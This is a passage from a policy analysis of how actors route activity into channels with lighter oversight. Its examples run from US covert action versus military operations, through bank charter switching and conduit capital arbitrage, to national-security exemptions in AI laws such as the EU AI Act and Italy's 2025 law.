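The third condition is much looser than it sounds. The armed forces plan for many wars that will probably never happen, and Chesney explains that such planning can begin long before any conflict. Suppose the Pentagon has approved a plan for a possible war with a country that is at peace with the United States. If soldiers secretly enter that country to prepare for the war, and the defence secretary has approved the mission, it can count as a traditional military activity. The same mission carried out by CIA officers under their own director would need a finding, unless it counted as routine support or fell under another exclusion.

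The limits of routine support are also in dispute. The Senate committee's examples of routine work include hiding radios or weapons and leasing a building from an owner who doesn't know what it is for. The committee wrote that secretly recruiting local people to help an invasion is not routine and needs a finding. But according to DeVine, the Pentagon classes such recruitment as "operational preparation of the environment", a type of traditional military activity. Wall supports the military's position, arguing that the distinction applies only to work outside a military commander's control.

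Wall also notes that committee reports can persuade a court but do not bind it. Chesney thinks this matters little in practice, because such disputes arise between officials and committees and rarely reach a judge. When Bush signed the bill in 1991, he called the definition of covert action unnecessary and said he would bear in mind the "historic missions" of the armed forces. The most important boundary in the system therefore depends on committee language that Congress never enacted and that the president who signed the law accepted only in part.

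### The two channels compared

Lawyers call the military channel "Title 10" and the intelligence channel "Title 50", after the parts of the US Code that contain most of the relevant law.

| | Covert action (Title 50) | Unacknowledged military operation (Title 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a finding | The president or defence secretary if hostilities are only anticipated. During open hostilities, military orders decide |
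| Who receives notice | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | The defence committees |
| When | Before the action starts, with exceptions | Usually after it starts, often in a briefing on a wider campaign |
| Who oversees | The House and Senate intelligence committees | The House and Senate armed services committees, with the appropriations committees |

The difference in approval is modest. Chesney considers a defence secretary's approval much better than leaving the decision to a field commander. A secretary is still less directly accountable to voters than a president, and has less reason to worry about diplomatic damage. Military orders can also add stricter rules. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, said he allowed no lethal action by US forces without first informing the president or getting his approval. He said he also had the standing orders changed to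 match, but his successors could change them back.

Chesney found a wider gap in notice to Congress. When he wrote, no statute required the Pentagon to report an unacknowledged operation the way the CIA must report a covert action. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires notice when forces enter "hostilities", but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, including drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities under that law. Reading the word narrowly reduces what the Pentagon must report under the resolution. The same reading would shrink the exclusion for traditional military activities, which also depends on hostilities, but the executive need not read the word the same way in both laws.

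### Special operations after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the two channels together. Eight days later a CIA officer left for Afghanistan with $9 million to pay local commanders, and CIA teams and Army Special Forces then fought side by side. President George W. Bush said the war would not end until the United States had defeated every terrorist group with global reach. Chesney infers that the Pentagon probably approved plans against many such groups, which would make hostilities "anticipated" in much of the world.

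The Senate intelligence committee tried to narrow the exclusion in 2003, as special operations units took on a larger role. In a classified annex, it wrote that an unacknowledged operation would count as traditional military activity only in a country where US forces were openly present. Elsewhere, the same operation would need a presidential finding. The Pentagon resisted, and so did the armed services committees, which would have lost some oversight to the intelligence committees. A committee that oversees an exempt channel therefore has its own reason to keep work in that channel. The final report on that year's bill denied that anything had changed.

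Navy SEALs from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret units, carried out the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. Yet the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, called it a "title 50" operation and said he had held overall command, while adding that a JSOC admiral was the real commander. Wall explains that the raid could not be a traditional military activity, because the chain of command ran through the CIA and the government had not at first intended to acknowledge it. If the SEALs had carried out the same mission under the defence secretary, it might have come under military rules.

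This could still be channel shopping, even though covert action needs the president's finding and normally notice to the intelligence committees. The channels differ in more than how Congress learns of an operation. Press reports at the time suggested that JSOC needed the consent of the country where it used force and the CIA did not, so military units might sometimes prefer to work under the CIA's authority.

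The debate over drones raised the same issue. Chesney describes a 2011 strike in Yemen, carried out under CIA authority with both CIA and military drones, that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen. He finds nothing in Title 50 that lets the CIA ignore the law of war, which binds the whole government. He is less sure that the same is true of the rules on other countries' sovereignty. Unlike the CIA, the Pentagon had a public policy of following law-of-war standards in every operation, though Chesney sees considerable reason to believe the CIA followed them too.

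The choice of the CIA also has ordinary explanations. Pakistan's government may have found a CIA operation easier to tolerate than an openly military one, and the CIA had hunted bin Laden for a decade and started using drones early because of that hunt. The public record isn't enough to separate these motives. It does show that there may be no single least-scrutinised channel, because one channel can have stricter approval requirements than another but looser limits on where an agency may act.

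### Accountability gap or overlapping authority

In 2009 the House intelligence committee accused the Pentagon of labelling secret intelligence-gathering as preparation for military operations, even when the work had only a slight link to some hypothetical future operation. The committee said the work therefore often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees, and that the defence committees could not be expected to oversee matters outside their jurisdiction. It made much the same complaint in 2016.

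Wall, who had been a senior legal adviser to US special operations forces in the Middle East, rejects this. He argues that the defence secretary has powers under both Title 10 and Title 50, so soldiers who gather intelligence are not using the CIA's authority. The armed services committees oversee everything the military does under Title 10, and special operations commanders brief them regularly. In his view the dispute is mostly about which committee oversees what, and Congress should settle it by assigning oversight according to who commands and funds an operation. He also endorses the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a single joint intelligence committee.

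Wall is right that overlap does not prove evasion. Two bodies can lawfully do similar work, and a move that displeases one committee may leave another fully informed. But regular briefings do not create a duty to report each sensitive operation. Chesney accepts that the armed services committees may already know a great deal about JSOC's work, and replies that, if so, a law requiring that they be kept informed would do no harm. Wall also quotes Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel, who thought that government lawyers naturally prefer the military label because it avoids notice to Congress. Wall cites the remark as an example of a misperception, but it is also an insider's account of the incentive to use that label.

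Wall and Chesney disagree most sharply about how much oversight the military label removes. Wall argues that only the armed services committees oversee an operation that the defence secretary orders under Title 10, even if its purpose is to gather intelligence. Chesney answers that the exclusion only takes an activity out of the rules for covert action. A separate law requires every agency to report intelligence activities to the intelligence committees, and nothing in the exclusion cancels it. His reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion appears only in the definition of covert action. It also limits the damage if officials apply the military label too generously.

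Wall's reading of "acknowledged" has the opposite effect. He suggests that an operation might fall outside covert action if officials intend to acknowledge it two years later. The statute sets no deadline for acknowledgement, so this reading is possible. But if an unrecorded plan to acknowledge an operation later were enough, almost any operation could escape the definition.

One of Chesney's four recommendations would require the president, or at least the defence secretary, to approve any lethal operation in a country where US forces are not openly fighting, whichever agency carries it out. Another would give the armed services committees notice of unacknowledged military operations in such countries and let the committees' senior lawyers attend the most restricted briefings. Both rules would apply without anyone first having to decide whether an operation was a traditional military activity.

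### Cyber operations

Hacking is even harder to classify. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, says it is outdated to sort such operations into traditional military activity or intelligence collection. Code that copies files from a foreign network can often also shut that network down, and Wall notes that one government hacker may find a system, judge its importance and damage it within seconds. A test of "primary purpose" is hard to apply when the code serves both purposes from the start. Many of the same people also do both kinds of work, because US Cyber Command, a military body, works closely with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency.

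For years officials could not agree whether secret military hacking needed a finding. Legislators complained in 2018 that the disagreement had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could conduct openly, and that the executive had "squandered years" in discussion. Congress settled the matter that year. Under 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the defence secretary prepares for cyber operations and conducts them when authorised, including clandestine ones. The new rule, quoted by DeVine, is that a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Such an operation can form part of an approved military plan, defend against attacks or support information operations, and it need not take place near any fighting.

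The word "traditional" fits secret hacking poorly, because the activity has so little history. But the change has an advantage over the 1991 settlement, because Congress put the classification in the statute, where everyone can read it. Congress also widened the exempt category deliberately, so officials who rely on it for secret hacking are using the law as intended.

Congress attached duties to military operations in separate provisions.

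- Under 10 U.S.C. 395, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing of sensitive cyber operations, within 48 hours afterwards. These are operations intended to cause effects outside places where US forces are already fighting. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, the current rule also looks at risk, including collateral effects, political retaliation and unintended detection. Covert actions are excluded because they have their own rules.
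- Under 10 U.S.C. 130f, the secretary must give similar notice of sensitive operations outside cyberspace. By 2022 these included missions to kill or capture particular people outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, the use of force there in defence of US or partner forces, and hostage rescues.
- Other provisions require quarterly briefings on cyber operations and monthly briefings on counterterrorism.

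These duties close part of the gap that Chesney described in 2012. They depend mainly on where an operation happens and what effects it could have, so officials cannot avoid them by calling it a traditional military activity. In the Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework*, Chesney later described the law on military cyber operations as the product of "recurring and constructive congressional engagement".

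The rule added to make the Pentagon report military operations to Congress provides less oversight before an operation starts than the covert action rules do. The president need not sign a finding, and notice comes afterwards, too late for legislators to object. That notice goes to the defence committees, so the intelligence committees may still learn nothing. The Pentagon also makes the first judgement about whether an operation is risky enough to report.

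Preparation is another weak point. Suppose Cyber Command hides code in a foreign power grid so that it can cut the electricity in a future war. Until someone activates the code, the Pentagon can say that it has caused no effect and that no one yet intends it to. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that section 395 leaves the oversight of some such preparation unchanged when it comes before a conventional attack. But the code is a risk from the first day, because the other country may find it and mistake it for the start of an attack. The quarterly briefings may cover the code, but they can come months after it is planted.

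### What exposed cases can support

Nearly everything known about how officials choose channels for covert action comes from operations that went wrong or leaked. Iran-Contra came out in late 1986, after Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. The reporting rules then in force had exposed neither operation. Operations that stayed secret are missing from the public record, so nobody outside the government can say how often officials choose a channel to avoid oversight.

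The known cases also leave out the rules' successes. If a president refuses to sign a finding, or a CIA lawyer stops a proposal before it reaches the White House, there is usually no scandal to investigate. The known cases could therefore make the finding requirement look weaker than it is. This should also concern anyone who wants to copy the model elsewhere, as the law professor Ashley Deeks has proposed for AI.

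The history of the rules is better evidence, because Congress publishes its statutes and most of its committee reports whether or not an operation fails. It supports a fairly firm conclusion that the wording of a rule affects which agencies and activities it covers. A rule that named the CIA did not bind the Army, and a ban that did not name the NSC led to years of argument over whether it applied there. A rule about hidden influence abroad covered every agency but exempted "traditional" military activities, so its effect on the military depended on what "traditional" meant.

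The record is much weaker on motive. Iran-Contra is strong evidence of evasion because investigators obtained testimony and internal documents. For special operations after 2001, however, outsiders mainly have complaints from committees that wanted more jurisdiction and denials from officials who wanted less oversight. A lack of new complaints would not settle the question either, because a committee can put its objections in a classified annex, as the Senate committee did in 2003.

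## What financial regulation shows about moving activity to lighter rules

The record of covert action includes scandals and statutes, but no count of how often officials chose a channel to escape oversight. Economists have been able to measure such choices in banking, because banks file accounts every quarter and examiners grade them all on the same scale. Some rules also changed for reasons unrelated to the affected banks' lending, which helps separate a rule's effect from other influences.

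A bank can look for a more lenient supervisor, or it can keep its supervisor and change the legal form of a deal. Business can also drift to firms outside a rule without anyone deciding to move it. The four questions used earlier to spot channel shopping would miss this drift because nobody chose the channel.

### The same rules under two supervisors

A US bank can have a national charter, which puts it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or a state charter. A state bank is supervised by its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners rate every bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs urgent attention). A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can lead to orders to change how it operates.

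Average ratings from two supervisors can differ simply because different kinds of bank choose each one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using exam rotations from 1996 to 2010. A 1994 law had led state and federal examiners to alternate at most healthy state banks every 12 or 18 months. Both examine the same bank under the same rules, and their turns follow a fixed schedule.

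Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. The federal share was 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners also made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal examiners' decisions. Under federal examiners, banks reported slightly more bad loans, slightly more capital and slightly lower profits. New lending did not fall, which is evidence against the objection that strict supervision reduces local credit, at least in the short run.

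Banks knew in advance which examiner would visit next, and some of their figures began to change two quarters before a federal visit. The true difference between examiners may therefore be larger than the measured one.

The evidence on harm is weaker. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners. The more harshly federal examiners had rated a bank relative to state examiners, the more likely it was to get into serious trouble later. But the examination schedule did not determine which states had lenient examiners. Local unemployment was the best predictor of leniency, and a slump can cause bank failures too. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 draft that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but changed this to "may adversely impact" in the published version (2014). They also found that state agencies lacked money and staff, but found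 no support for the suspicion that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

A quick check would have no reason to undo a thorough one's results, so Agarwal and colleagues reject the defence that the rotation simply saves effort by alternating the two. The reform that moved banks from yearly oversight by both supervisors to alternation was meant to cut paperwork, but it also diluted the stricter supervisor's influence. Agarwal and colleagues found that, compared with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that mostly make home loans), these banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans after the change.

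These were mostly small banks, and none of them picked its examiner. The study shows that banks would gain from choosing their supervisor, even when both channels have the same rules, but it does not show that they try to.

### Banks that change supervisor

Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, involving more than a tenth of all banks. A third of the changes followed mergers, when two banks with different supervisors have to settle on one, and he excluded these from his main analysis.

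Many of the other reasons for switching were innocent. Chase Manhattan changed the supervisor of its Delaware bank in 1990 to sell insurance, and HSBC's US arm changed its charter in 2004 to expand across the country more easily. The earlier paper *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003) found signs that switching also let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and discouraged any change that would make their work harder.

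Rosen looked at profits and failures to judge whether switching did harm. From the year before a switch to five years after it, banks' return on assets rose by about 0.09 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not switch, or roughly a tenth of the average return. Switchers also funded themselves with less of their owners' money, which is riskier. But 1.46% of them failed within five years, against a predicted 1.82%, a difference that could be due to chance. He concluded that competition between supervisors was mostly beneficial, although the gains appeared only from 1992 onwards.

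His method has a weakness because banks chose when to switch. A bank that expected a good few years might have switched and then prospered anyway. His data also end before the crisis, so they cover a period when failures were rare.

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, used fees to separate the effect of switching charters from the effect of a bank's health. The OCC, which charters national banks, and the states charge different fees, and some fees jump at particular asset sizes, as New York's did at $50 million. Rezende calculated what each bank would pay under each charter based only on its size, and used the difference to isolate the effect of switching. Switching raised a bank's chance of a good rating, a 1 or a 2, to almost 100%. This happened whether banks moved from national to state charters or the reverse, so it cannot be explained by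 one side being more lenient. Regulators seem instead to favour banks that have just joined them.

Rezende also found that switchers failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so a switcher's new rating could not be trusted as much as another bank's. This can be reconciled with Rosen's finding that switchers failed no more often than their own earlier accounts would predict, because switching can make the supervisor's records less reliable even if it leaves the bank no riskier. Rezende's method assumes that the fee schedules affect ratings only by causing switches.

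Most bank supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they oversee, so they lose revenue when a bank switches to another supervisor. When Chase took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC, which supervises national banks, lost 2% of its budget, according to Rosen. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and AIG

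The best-known cases involve the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that then supervised thrifts. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, came under its supervision by becoming a thrift in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which linked the move to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of option mortgages, which can let borrowers pay so little that their debt grows.

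Countrywide kept the same business but moved to a regulator of its choice, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), after its previous supervisors became stricter. The OTS would still have counted as an equivalent overseer, because it could see the company's books and had the power to act. The case suggests adding a condition that the new overseer has a record of using its powers.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) already supervised Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to late corrective action, after the OTS and the FDIC had disagreed about how to deal with the bank.

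AIG, an insurance group, owned a small savings bank, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of the whole group. A London-based unit had sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against losses on bonds, and in 2008 AIG could not meet the resulting demands for cash. The US government committed about $182 billion to the rescue. An insurer can have ordinary reasons to own a savings bank, so the case is better evidence that the OTS was unsuited to supervising AIG's business than that AIG chose it for lighter rules.

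People remember all of these cases because the firms collapsed or needed rescuing. Colonial Bank is a smaller example of the same pattern. It changed supervisor in 1997, 2003 and 2008, and failed in 2009. The OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank when it made the last change, and Rezende reports that the OCC believed its own findings had prompted the move.

### Changing the legal form of $100 million

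Banks must fund part of what they own with capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so banks have a reason to keep capital low. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the international minimum was 8% of assets, weighted by risk.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez studied a way for banks to reduce sharply the capital they were required to hold in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013). A bank set up a separate company, called a conduit, to hold loans and mortgage securities. The conduit raised the money by selling commercial paper, which is debt that it had to repay within weeks. Investors bought it because the bank guaranteed repayment.

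The amount of capital a bank had to hold depended on the kind of guarantee it gave. If the bank promised to pay in all circumstances, regulators called this a credit guarantee and treated the assets as if the bank still held them. If it promised to pay only while the assets were not in default, they called it a liquidity guarantee and required little or no capital. Banks then defined default so that the paper would nearly always fall due before the assets counted as in default. In the crisis, no investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money.

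For $100 million of assets with a full risk weight, the arithmetic is as follows.

| How the bank holds the assets | Share that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 100% | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 US rule | 0% | $0 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, under the 2004 US rule | 10% | $0.8 million |

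Suppose the assets lose $5 million. If they are on the balance sheet, the bank's capital covers the loss and $3 million is left. If they are in the conduit under the 2004 rule, the loss exceeds the capital set aside by $4.2 million, and the bank still has to pay. Economically, the two cases are nearly the same, so this is an unusually pure example of regulatory arbitrage. The table leaves out a small credit guarantee that most conduits also had, covering perhaps 5 to 10% of their assets.

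In the cost model, the saving is the yearly cost of $7.2 million in capital. If shareholders' money costs a bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money (an invented figure), the bank saves $720,000 a year. Qualifying cost very little. US banks also faced a cruder test based on their total assets. To keep a conduit out of that test, they sold outsiders a note covering the loss they expected in normal times and kept the rest of the risk themselves. By one industry estimate, these notes came to a thousandth of the conduit's assets, or $100,000 in this example.

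Several kinds of evidence connect conduits to the capital rule.

- **Timing.** The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the collapse of Enron led accounting authorities to reconsider such vehicles. It took off again after July 2004, when US bank regulators made the lighter treatment permanent. Paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007.
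- **Who used them.** Among 126 large US and European banks, those with less equity for their size made more use of liquidity guarantees. A difference of one standard deviation in equity went with a difference in use of about 40% of the average.
- **A comparison product.** Credit guarantees did almost the same job but saved no capital, and banks short of equity made no more use of them than others did.
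- **Spain and Portugal.** Regulators there required the same capital whether the assets were in a conduit or on the balance sheet. Banks in those countries sponsored no conduits.

The credit guarantee comparison is the most persuasive evidence. If weak banks had wanted conduits for some other reason, such as reaching new investors, they should have used both kinds. The timing is less convincing by itself, because the years after 2004 were also a housing boom. Equity was also not randomly assigned to banks, though the analysis allowed for lasting differences between banks and yearly changes in each country.

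When investors stopped buying the commercial paper in August 2007, the banks bore the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimated these at between $68 billion and $204 billion, depending on how much value the assets had lost.

### Business that leaves without a shopper

A stricter rule can also send customers elsewhere. Leakage is the part of a decline under a rule that growth outside the rule replaces:

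leakage = rise in the activity outside the rule ÷ fall in the activity under the rule

If a rule makes the banks it covers cut lending by £300 million, and other banks lend £100 million more in response, leakage is one-third and total lending falls by £200 million. If leakage stayed at one-third, the covered banks would have to cut lending by £450 million for the total to fall by £300 million.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) also found a figure of roughly one-third, in Britain. From 1998 to 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, set a separate capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. The requirements covered British banks and foreign banks' British subsidiaries, 104 in the sample. They did not cover 173 branches of foreign banks, which can do similar business but are legally part of a company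 abroad and follow its home country's rules.

The authors used 132 changes in these requirements. The comparison would be worthless if the FSA had raised a bank's requirement because the bank was lending recklessly, since the lending would then have caused the change in the requirement. They argue that this did not happen, because FSA reviews concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting. Later inquiries criticised the FSA for neglecting banks' finances. Recent loan losses explained only about 1% of the variation in requirements. The authors also allowed for changes in demand for loans in different parts of the economy.

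Banks with higher requirements lent less, and foreign branches competing with them lent more. The result probably understates total leakage, because firms could also borrow from abroad or issue bonds, although the authors think these are poorer substitutes for most borrowers. Economic growth could explain some of the branches' extra lending, because average requirements tended to rise when the economy grew faster, and branches would want to lend more at those times anyway.

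Anyone who calls regulation futile should notice the other two-thirds. The rule lost part of its effect, but it still reduced lending.

A banking group that owns both a subsidiary and a branch can book a loan at the branch. In a companion study, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that such transfers explain only part of the leakage, because rival banks also took the business. Making each foreign bank operate in a single legal form would not stop the leakage. The three concluded that countries have to cooperate.

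Much US mortgage lending moved from banks to lenders that take no deposits, whose market share nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) compares areas where local banks were more and less exposed to new burdens, such as higher capital requirements and mortgage lawsuits. Banks retreated further where the burdens were heavier, and non-bank lenders filled part of the gap. The paper attributes roughly 60% of the non-banks' growth in those years to regulation and 30% to better technology. The local comparisons are solid evidence that regulation mattered, but the percentages come from a model of the market and depend more on its assumptions.

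Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, compared lending between countries and found that banks moved money towards places with fewer restrictions. This pattern was much stronger when the receiving country protected property and creditors well. Countries differ in many ways besides their bank rules, so this evidence is less conclusive than the British study. But it fits the cost model, in which light rules attract little business to a channel that is otherwise a bad place to operate.

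### The repairs after 2008

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the remaining agencies. Section 612 of the Act also generally bars a bank under a serious enforcement order from switching between state and national charters. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains how agencies apply the rule. Such a bank can switch only if the new supervisor has a plan to address the problem and the current one does not object, so it can no longer change supervisors simply because it prefers another agency.

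Closing the OTS changed how the lenders it affected behaved, but it also moved some activity out of reach. Buchak and colleagues examined the transfer of thrifts to the OCC as one of several regulatory burdens. They found that lending by traditional lenders fell where more of them had been under the OTS, and that non-banks, which the change did not cover, took some of the business.

Congress left the choice between state and national charters in place. In 2025 the analyst Karen Petrou said in Banking Dive's *Making sense of the 'crazy quilt' of financial regulators* that attempts to merge agencies fail because institutions "want things the way they are". She said banks do not want to lose arbitrage between the two charters, among other things.

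Another reform was to supervise whole corporate groups, so that one small part of a firm like AIG could not determine who supervised the rest. The Federal Reserve took over supervision of thrifts' parent companies. A new council of regulators could also place a large non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision, as it did with AIG in 2013. The council released AIG in 2017, and by the end of 2018 its designation no longer applied to any of the four firms it had chosen. The power to extend a rule case by case is useful only while officials are willing to use it.

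Group supervision also does not address competition from other groups, which contributed to the problem in the British evidence. Requiring equal capital for equal risk, as Spain and Portugal did, removes the reason to change a deal's legal form. US regulators withdrew their special treatment of conduits in 2010. However, the Iberian evidence covers only two countries, and closing a channel does not guarantee sound banking. Spain later had a severe banking crisis, caused largely by property loans that its banks held on their balance sheets.

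Congress gave the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) explicit power to act against evasion in swaps, which are contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to things such as interest rates. The CFTC adopted a rule against deliberately structuring a business or a transaction abroad to avoid US requirements. It judges an arrangement by its substance, whatever its label. A firm with a legitimate business purpose has a good defence.

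Banks found ways to move activity without breaking that rule. In 2013 the CFTC said it would apply many of its requirements to foreign affiliates whose swaps a US parent guaranteed. Some large banks then removed the guarantees. The change was real because customers lost a formal promise, though many presumably still expected the parent to step in. Benos, Payne and Vasios (2016), in a Bank of England working paper, found a similar shift after the US required certain swaps to trade on regulated platforms. In euro swaps, most trading between dealers' US and non-US desks moved to the non-US desks of the same institutions. Anti-evasion rules are much less effective against a real change that costs a bank little than against a sham one.

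Regulators also accept foreign rules in place of their own when they judge the results comparable. The CFTC calls this substituted compliance, and the EU calls it equivalence. It spares a firm from following two rulebooks and gives it less reason to move a trade from one country to the other. But the judgement can go badly wrong when regulators base it mainly on the text of the rules. Before the crisis, European authorities had accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor for AIG. The rotation study also points to this risk, since state and federal examiners reached different results with the same text.

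### Stablecoins and private credit

Some of these choices also exist in newer markets. The US passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025 to regulate stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. Issuers with up to $10 billion in tokens can choose state supervision if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. This is a sensible way to treat small firms, but it relies on similar rules producing similar supervision. The Act also bars issuers from paying interest to holders. Savers would find it hard to distinguish interest from rewards that a crypto exchange pays customers for holding the tokens, but the ban covers only issuers. Banks complained about this gap within weeks of the Act's passage.

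In private credit, investment funds make loans that banks might once have made. Banks often lend to these funds, and by 2025 US banks had more than $1 trillion in loans to non-bank financial firms of all kinds. A bank that lends $100 million directly to a company needs $8 million of capital under the basic minimum requirement. If it lends the same amount to a fund through a well-protected senior loan, the risk weight can be as low as 20%, which reduces the requirement to $1.6 million.

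This resembles the arrangement in the conduit table, but here the fund's investors take the first losses, so real risk leaves the bank and part of the lower requirement is justified. Borrowers also choose these funds for speed and privacy, so the growth of private credit is poor evidence of arbitrage unless a study separates these motives, as the conduit study did with its two types of guarantee.

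### What carries over to national security AI

The finding that applies best to AI is that a bank's rating changed when its overseer rotated, even though the rules stayed the same. The difference was largest for management quality, the part of the rating that depended most on judgement. AI assessments also depend heavily on judgement, such as whether a risk is acceptable or human oversight is suitable. Even if the US policy for national security systems copied the civilian practices word for word, agencies could apply them much more leniently inside the exempt channel.

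The conduits suggest a way to look for routing. Banks used the guarantee that reduced the capital they had to hold, rather than a nearly identical one that did not. An investigator could check whether an agency keeps choosing the arrangement with fewer duties when two would do the same job. An intelligence office that gives detectives lists of names, when it could as easily lend them its tool, would be a case to examine.

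Much of the measurement used in finance cannot be applied to security agencies, because they have nothing like market prices or quarterly accounts. Suppose a department's public inventory falls from 30 AI tools to 20 after a new duty begins. The ten missing tools may now run on a classified network, or the department may have scrapped them. Outsiders cannot apply the leakage formula because they cannot see how many tools are on the classified side. Bank failures are also hard to hide, whereas a tool that wrongly flags people can do so for years without any event that forces an inquiry.

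A security agency is also part of the state, so the state is not its opponent as it is a bank's, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another. The contrast with banks is not complete, since bank regulators wrote the 2004 conduit rule themselves and some supervisors depend on fees from the banks they rate. But those supervisors did not run the banks, while an agency that classifies its own AI system decides which rules it must follow.

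Secrecy is easier to defend in security work than in banking, but two of the best studies in this section used confidential records. The FSA did not publish each bank's capital requirement, and US examiners do not publish their ratings, but researchers with access to the files at central banks could measure leakage and leniency and publish the totals without naming a bank. Counting the AI systems that moved into an exempt channel in a given year would not require revealing what they do.

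## Rules on scope and classification that make routing harder

A legislature can make an exempt channel harder to misuse by changing who may enter it and on what terms. In the cost model, most of these rules raise Q, the cost of qualifying, or E, the expected cost of sanctions and exposure for an actor that qualifies wrongly. Others narrow the difference in C, the cost of compliance, between the two channels.

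Most of the evidence for these rules comes from outside AI. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe ways firms could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They found little documented conduct of this kind so far, since the Act is new, and relied largely on precedents from other fields. Several enacted and proposed texts do show how such rules can be drafted.

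### Defining the exemption by use

The easiest way to use an agency's exemption is to hand the work to that agency, and the easiest way to use an exemption for a label or technique is to change the label. Yew and colleagues describe how seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms by using radiation and chemicals to breed similar crops that did not legally count as "genetically modified". Defining an exemption by use makes routing harder because the actor has to change the activity itself. Congress took this approach in 1991, when it defined covert action by its purpose after officials had moved secret work to an office that earlier laws did not name.

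Italy's AI law of September 2025 combines both methods. Article 6, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), the country's official journal, excludes four groups from the law, each only for a stated purpose:

- the intelligence services, for national security and in the ways that a 2007 intelligence law allows
- the national cybersecurity agency, when it protects national security in cyberspace
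- the armed forces, for national defence
- police forces, when they prevent or fight certain listed offences for the sake of national security.

The Italian law exempts an activity only if both the body and the purpose qualify, so moving work to a listed body is not enough. The police entry is the weakest of the four because a detective on a terrorism case could often describe the work as either national security or ordinary policing. This has limited effect because a national law cannot exempt police from the EU AI Act, and Article 1 of the Italian law requires courts to interpret it consistently with that Act.

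During the EU negotiations, ECNL proposed a narrower military exclusion, limited to "operations having military or defence implications" that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Because the exclusion was limited to operations, the Act would still have applied to a defence ministry's recruitment software. But on a literal reading, the Act would also have applied to AI used by an army defending its own country under national command, because that is not an EU foreign policy operation.

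A use-based rule fails when the user describes the use and nobody checks. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a "scientific research" exemption in the international whaling rules, an example that Yew and colleagues take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. A use-based rule doesn't reduce secrecy, but it is somewhat slower to apply, because an official can check a list of agencies in a minute, while each new use may need a lawyer.

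### Requiring an exclusive purpose

The exclusive-purpose test raises Q further, because a supplier must build a separate product or give up its civilian customers. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. A supplier that already sells to civilians gains from a separate exempt version only if building and maintaining it costs less than it saves. For a complex data platform, €400,000 would pay for a handful of engineers for a year, so the estimate supports Vogiatzoglou's doubt that many companies would bother to build one. The estimate is of little use for products that the Act bans, because an exempt version saves the whole product rather than just the cost of compliance.

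A supplier can also choose how to describe its system's purpose. Under the EU Act, responsibility can pass to a customer that changes a system's intended purpose, so Yew and colleagues expect some providers to define that purpose narrowly and be "unimaginative" about what customers will do with the system. A maker of analysis software could write "counter-terrorism" in its documents and leave the police to find the other uses themselves. The test therefore has to cover marketing and actual customers as well as the declared purpose.

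A strict test for one exemption also achieves little if another provision excludes the same activity. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that even where a research exemption does not apply, a law's definition of deployment can exclude systems that a company uses only internally. Drafters who tighten an exemption therefore need to check the definitions too.

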